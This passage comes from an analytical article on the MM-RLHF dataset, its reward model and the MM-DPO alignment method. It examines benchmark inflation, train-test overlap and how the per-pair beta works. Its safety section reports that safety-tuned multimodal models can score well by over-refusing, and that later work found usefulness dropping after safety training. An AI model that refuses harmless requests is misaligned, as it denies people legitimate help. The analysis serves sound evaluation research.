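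Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that writing style is the cause. A fixed group of models answered the MM-RLHF questions, and the stronger ones won more often, so a reward model can learn to recognize their style instead of checking the answer against the picture. In their own pipeline, one randomly chosen model usually writes all the answers to a question, which removes most of this clue. The experiment fits their explanation but doesn't separate the effect of style from the effects of question choice or the annotators' tastes.

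Their full training run shows the same advantage from training on MM-RLHF and testing on its own benchmark. Adding cleaned versions of MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle to the training data raised ACC on MM-RLHF-RewardBench from 82.4% to 89.4%. The score on VL-RewardBench rose by only 1.4 points, and the score on Multimodal RewardBench hardly changed.

Test questions may also have leaked directly into the training data. The first paper does not mention removing them when it describes the sampling, and R1-Reward trained on "all instances" of MM-RLHF. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B's 71% on short answers suggests that it had not simply memorized the test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks and still reached 89% to 91%, so a model can score high without having seen the exact questions.

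A model can also do well without any multimodal preference data. Six of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared for the BaseReward paper contain only text. Two selections from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-graded answers, each gave 82% ACC. A mixture of smaller text sets gave 85%, or 144 correct pairs, as many as MM-RLHF-Reward-7B got right in the first paper. The other three text sets gave 68% to 80%. The image-based sets RLAIF-V and MMPR gave 72% and 64%.

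These results show that a score in the low 80s is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from human judgments about images. They don't show that a model can do well on the test without the images, because the text-trained models were given the images and their base model is stronger than LLaVA-OV-7B. Showing that would require a run with the images removed.

### Results on other tests

VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs covering general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the first paper that MM-RLHF-Reward-7B was "comparable to or exceeding" GPT-4o on both this test and their own. Their table contradicts this for VL-RewardBench, with 50.15% for their model and 62.40% for GPT-4o. The first figure is accuracy over all pairs, while the second is the mean of the three categories. GPT-4o leads by 16 points over all pairs (65.8% to 50.15%) and by 11 points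 on the category mean (62.40% to 51.0%). MM-RLHF-Reward-7B did outperform several 72-billion-parameter models, as the first paper claimed, but those models scored below 50%.

On Multimodal RewardBench, *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.2% for MM-RLHF-Reward-7B and 74.9% for GPT-4o, while most other papers give 67.1% and 70.8%. The higher figures average four groups of questions instead of seven categories, so safety counts for a quarter of the total. This raises the average for MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, which scores 92.9% on safety. GPT-4o leads by three or four points in both sets of figures.

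MM-RLHF-Reward-7B also transfers unevenly to three newer tests. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports that it scores 52.2% on VideoRewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. On MR²Bench, which asks for the best of four answers, the model picks correctly 45.0% of the time for images and 36.6% for video, compared with 25% for guessing.

The next table compares the main competitors on the two older tests. VL-RewardBench figures are shares of all pairs.

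| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | 50.2 | 67.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| R1-Reward, original | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| R1-Reward, retest | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| DT2IT-MRM on Qwen3-VL | 83.5 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 75.3 |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench don't match its total, and they could not check the result because the model is not public. Applying the category weights that reproduce GPT-4o's total to BaseReward's scores would give about 86%, so the error may be in the category scores or in the total.

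Wang and colleagues trained the model in *MSRL* with reinforcement learning, first on 400,000 text-only preferences, then with captions in place of images, and finally on the images themselves. It reached 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, using category means and the four-group average. Without the text stage, the scores were 66.6% and 76.2%. This supports the BaseReward finding that a multimodal judge can learn much of what it needs from text.

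### Overlap between training and test data

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them. The advantage disappeared on the remaining 921 pairs. The overlapping pairs make up 26% of the test, so an advantage of 16 to 20 points on them adds roughly four or five points to the overall score.

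R1-Reward, BaseReward and VL-MDR all trained on RLAIF-V, so their VL-RewardBench scores are probably too high. The overlap also casts doubt on the 92.4% that a model trained on RLAIF-V alone scored on the hallucination questions. DT2IT-MRM used RLAIF-V too, but its developers first removed overlapping samples, so its 83.5% should be less inflated if their search caught these pairs. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B did not train on RLAIF-V, but it would still be far behind BaseReward and VL-MDR if their scores were lowered by five points.

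### Scores and usefulness

A reward model's practical value depends on how well it picks or labels answers for another model, which its benchmark rank predicts poorly. Li and colleagues trained small scoring layers on top of frozen Qwen3-VL models, using captions with deliberately altered details instead of human preferences. They had each scorer choose the best of 16 answers. On hard questions about images, their 2-billion-parameter scorer chose better than their 8-billion one, although it ranked lower on VL-RewardBench. Another scorer, trained on the answering model's own mistakes, reduced hallucinated objects in captions by about five percentage points, but its VL-RewardBench score fell.

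Chen and colleagues tested MM-RLHF-Reward-7B directly by using it and other reward models to label preference pairs, then training LLaVA-OV-7B on each set with DPO. LLaVA-OV-7B's score on WildVision, a test of conversation about images, rose from 54.9 to 67.1 with labels from MM-RLHF-Reward-7B and to 68.3 with labels from VL-MDR. On MMHal, a hallucination test, it rose from 3.2 to 4.1 and 4.2 respectively. The models trained on the two sets of labels scored almost the same, although the reward models are 21 points apart on VL-RewardBench's category mean. The questions came from LLaVA-RLHF, a source of conversational data, and MM-RLHF-Reward-7B judges long answers best.

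## Aligning a model with MM-DPO

With the reward model trained, the team used it to decide how strongly each preference pair should affect the model being aligned. The starting point was DPO, which *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the de facto standard for preference optimization in these models. DPO uses two copies of a model. One changes during training, and the other, the reference model, stays as it was. Each pair carries this loss:

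loss = −log σ(β × h)

h = log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The quantity h measures how far the trained model has moved towards the preferred answer. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss then falls only to 0.626.

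The coefficient β (beta) determines how large h must be before the loss becomes small. σ(β × h) reaches 0.9 when h is about 22 if β is 0.1, and when h is about 15 if β is 0.15. A larger β therefore tends to keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

### A separate beta for each pair

MM-DPO makes two changes. It trains on every pair of answers with different ranks, including the third-best answer against the worst. Both may be poor, and the difference between them slight, yet plain DPO treats that pair the same as the best answer against the worst. To make clear-cut pairs count for more, Zhang and colleagues gave each pair its own β:

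β(d) = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−k × d)))

The margin d is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. β₀ is the starting value of β, w limits how far β can rise, and k controls how quickly it rises. The table uses the team's defaults of 0.1 for β₀ and 0.5 for both w and k. Its second column converts each margin into the reward model's probability that the annotators chose the better answer.

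| Reward margin | Probability | β from the formula | β within the stated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The team kept β between β₀ and (1 + w) × β₀. The formula never exceeds the upper bound, but the lower bound applies when the reward model contradicts the annotators by scoring the rejected answer higher. Such a pair gets β₀, the same as a tie. Without the lower bound, β would turn negative at margins below about −2.2, and training would push the model towards the rejected answer. MM-DPO therefore never gives a suspect pair a smaller β than plain DPO would, although the team presents the method partly as protection against noisy pairs. Contradictions are probably rare, because the reward model was trained on the same dataset.

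*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey by several of the same researchers, gives a different loss for MM-RLHF, in which the margin multiplies β directly. There, a margin of 4 would raise β to 0.4, and a tied pair would contribute nothing to training. The original paper uses the bounded formula.

### Why beta is not just a weight

The paper describes this scaling as a change to the loss weight of each pair, which is only partly right. The loss pushes h upwards with a strength of β × σ(−β × h). A loss weight of 1.5 would make this push 50% stronger at every value of h. Raising β from 0.10 to 0.15 has that effect at the start of training, when h is 0 and the push rises from 0.050 to 0.075. By the time h reaches 10, the two values of β give about the same push. At an h of 20, the push is 0.012 for the smaller β and 0.007 for the larger one.

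So MM-DPO learns faster from clear-cut pairs at first, but it also starts learning less from them sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how far training separates the two answers in each pair.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for text models, also raised β with the margin, but for the opposite reason. It treated pairs with a large margin as easy and uninformative, and raised β to make updates from them more cautious. (Its lead author, Junkang Wu, also co-authored MM-RLHF.) In a preliminary test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% when the two answers were close in quality. When the margin was large, a higher β tended to help.

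β-DPO takes its margin from the model in training, as β₀ × h. This needs no reward model, but the margin is zero for every pair when training begins. Wu and colleagues also averaged the margins over each batch of pairs and used one β for the whole batch, because separate values made training unstable. On a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with one β per batch and 16.8% with one per pair.

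MM-RLHF reports that taking the margin from the model being trained did not work, and suggests two possible reasons. Human-ranked data may contain little noise to correct, which would also leave less for MM-DPO to correct, and a multimodal model's own probabilities may be a poor guide to which pairs are good. The paper argues that a good external reward model solves the second problem and makes a separate β for each pair workable.

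Wu and colleagues had already tested external reward models on text, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. With the stronger of their two reward models, replacing a fixed β with one per pair lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 53.7% to 49.1%, while using one β per batch raised it to 54.9%. With the weaker reward model, a per-pair β also did slightly worse than a fixed one. So an external reward model is not enough by itself to make a per-pair β work. MM-DPO's narrow bounds may do more to keep training stable, since they let β rise by at most half, while the β-DPO formula has no upper limit.

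Favoring clear-cut pairs may also be a mistake. *DA-DPO* (2026) used held-out pairs sorted by difficulty to track the training of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open multimodal model. Plain DPO over-optimized the easy pairs, so DA-DPO slows learning on them, whereas MM-DPO at first speeds it up.

### Training and results

The team trained LLaVA-OV-7B, LLaVA-OV-0.5B and a 1-billion-parameter InternVL2 model. It froze the vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, and added a supervised loss. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between how likely two answers are, so it can fall even while both become less likely. The supervised loss counters this by directly raising the probability of example answers. The team tried five weights for the supervised loss, from 0 to 1, and five learning rates. InternVL2 did better without the supervised loss.

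The paper doesn't mention a separate validation set for this search, and the team compared values of w and k on the same benchmarks it used for the ablation. If the team chose the values based on test scores, the reported gains are somewhat too high. The table shows selected results for LLaVA-OV-7B.

| Test | What it covers | Scoring | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | Conversation | GPT-4o | 15.2 | 37.2 |
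| LLaVA-Wild, overall | Conversation | GPT-4o | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| MMHal, average score | Hallucination | GPT-4o | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Fixed answers | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics | Fixed answers | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| MMBench, Chinese | General knowledge | Fixed answers | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| MMStar | General knowledge | Fixed answers | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| Video-MME, with captions | Video | Fixed answers | 61.6 | 61.8 |
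| MME-RealWorld, English | High-resolution images | Fixed answers | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | Fixed answers | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Most scores rose, but by widely varying amounts. Conversation scores improved a lot, while general knowledge scores mostly changed by less than a point. Scores fell slightly on all three tests in the high-resolution and real-world group, which the team attributed to the dataset having few very high-resolution images. Scores on questions with several images rose a little, even though the dataset has no training material designed for them.

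GPT-4o graded the tests that need a judge, and it had also written some of the answers in the training data. A model that picks up GPT-4o's style could therefore score higher on these tests without interpreting pictures more accurately. One reason to suspect this is that the average score on MMHal rose by more than a quarter while the share of answers with hallucinations stayed at 38.54%. But style cannot explain the seven-point gain on OCRBench, where the answers are fixed. The model also improved modestly on two other hallucination tests.

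### The headline figures

The February 2025 abstract reports a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety for LLaVA-OV-7B. The introduction gives 11% and 57%, and adds that the reward model "further amplifies these gains", which suggests that 11% is the result without the reward model. However, the relative gains on LLaVA-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder and WildVision's overall rating also average 11% in the main results, which combine the dataset with MM-DPO. The main results also show a 65% fall in unsafe behavior, more than the abstract or the introduction reports. The ICML abstract omits the 19.5% and 60% figures.

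Other claims hold only for the largest model. The paper reports that the WildVision win rate rose by at least 50%, but it rose by about 17% for InternVL2 and 16% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B. The paper also reports that unsafe behavior fell by at least half, but it fell by 28% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B. For InternVL2, the printed averages show a 17% drop, but they do not match the individual test results. Recalculating the averages from those results gives a 31% drop.

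### Safety

MM-RLHF-SafetyBench combines nine measures from MultiTrust, an existing trustworthiness benchmark, with two from VLGuard. They cover images altered to mislead a model, attempts to bypass its safeguards, recognition of dangerous objects, and harmful requests. Six of the eleven scores measure unsafe behavior, and their average fell from 40.2% to 13.9% for LLaVA-OV-7B.

The two VLGuard tests account for two thirds of that fall. VLGuard supplied much of the safety training data, and the team used its prompts to write questions for their own safety data. The paper does not state which parts of VLGuard were used for training and which for testing. The tests have 558 and 442 questions, exactly 1,000 in total, which suggests a ready-made test set. If so, and if the team trained only on the rest of VLGuard, the training and test data would not directly overlap. Even then, the training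 questions were very similar to the test questions.

The average also gives every test equal weight, whatever its size. One test has only 18 questions, so its improvement from 16.7% to 0% represents three answers. The 500 altered pictures in the training data had little visible effect. LLaVA-OV-7B got slightly worse on one of the two tests of attacks that use altered pictures, from 37% to 40%, and slightly better on the other.

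A model could score very well on most of these tests by refusing everything, because none of them measures how often it refuses a harmless request. On 500 questions about recognizing dangerous objects, where refusing does not help, the model's score fell from 82% to 76%. The model may have become reluctant to discuss objects it still recognizes, but the score alone cannot show this.

Later work shows that the risk is real. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on about 39,000 preference pairs from other datasets, nearly a quarter of them about safety. One of their tests, SIUO, scores safety and usefulness separately. Plain DPO raised the 2-billion-parameter model's safety score from 43.1 to 70.7 but lowered its usefulness score from 49.7 to 26.3. MM-DPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's usefulness score from 92.2 to 76.1 without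 raising its safety score.

### How much the algorithm adds

The main results compare the original models with models trained using both the new data and the new algorithm. To separate the two effects, the team ran an ablation on a fifth of the data. Plain DPO on MM-RLHF improved results generally, with the largest gains in conversation and reading text, and MM-DPO improved them further. The dataset therefore accounts for at least part of the gains in the main results, but an ablation of this size cannot show how much the data and the algorithm each contribute when training uses all the data.

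In an outside comparison, Zou and colleagues trained models with plain DPO and with MM-DPO on the same pairs. The table gives averages over eight scores for safety, conversation and general ability.

| Qwen3-VL model | Before training | Plain DPO | MM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 56.9 | 60.4 | 56.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | 70.9 | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.6 |

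MM-DPO did clearly worse than plain DPO on the two smaller models and about the same on the largest. Over half of its drop on the 4-billion-parameter model comes from one score, the share of SIUO answers that are both safe and useful. The comparison is limited because MM-DPO was a baseline for the researchers' own method, and its results depend on the reward model that supplies the margins. The training data also consisted of ready-made pairs instead of full rankings, so the experiment tested the scaling of β but not the use of every pair in a ranking. Even so, the results give little reason to expect MM-DPO to beat plain DPO on new data.

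### Can small models improve themselves?

The MM-RLHF paper argues that small multimodal models cannot yet improve broadly by learning from their own answers. The team had LLaVA-OV-7B answer each question in the dataset eight times, ranked the answers with various reward models, and trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but all the results were far worse than those from training on the human-ranked pairs.

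Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons. Existing reward models had been trained mostly on conversations and natural photographs, so they were poor at scoring answers about charts or mathematics. On hard questions, all eight answers were also sometimes wrong, occasionally in exactly the same way. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, eight attempts will include a correct answer 57% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to 8%, so there is usually no good answer to learn from.

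The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. The human-ranked pairs contained answers from much stronger models, so the gap reflects better answers as well as better labels. The claim particularly concerns models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but the experiment used one with 7 billion. It also tested only DPO on answers collected in advance.

Seven months later, in the BaseReward project, Zhang and colleagues got a smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to improve on its own answers. The model answered each question eight times, as in the earlier experiment. They trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight and makes the better answers more likely. An answer that matched the known solution received a reward of 1, and the BaseReward model scored any other answer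 between 0 and 1.

Training with both types of reward raised all nine reported scores. WildVision, which tests conversation, went from 48.4 to 54.0, the mathematics test MathVista from 61.8 to 64.3, and MMStar from 54.7 to 56.9. With only the check against known solutions, the model got better at mathematics but worse at conversation. With only the reward model, the WildVision score rose as much as it did with both, but MathVista fell to 60.9.

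In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 questions, also with reinforcement learning. They scored answers with rules when a question had a definite solution and with a learned reward model when it was open-ended. Their best model improved by 9.5% on average across general and mathematical tests, and by 16% on mathematics. During training, the model tended to shorten its answers, sometimes making them less correct, so they penalized wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct one.

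These results contradict the broad claim that small models can't improve across many tasks by training on their own answers. The models still needed outside help from known solutions and reward models trained on large sets of preferences. The team's point about hard questions also holds for GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers that all receive the same reward.
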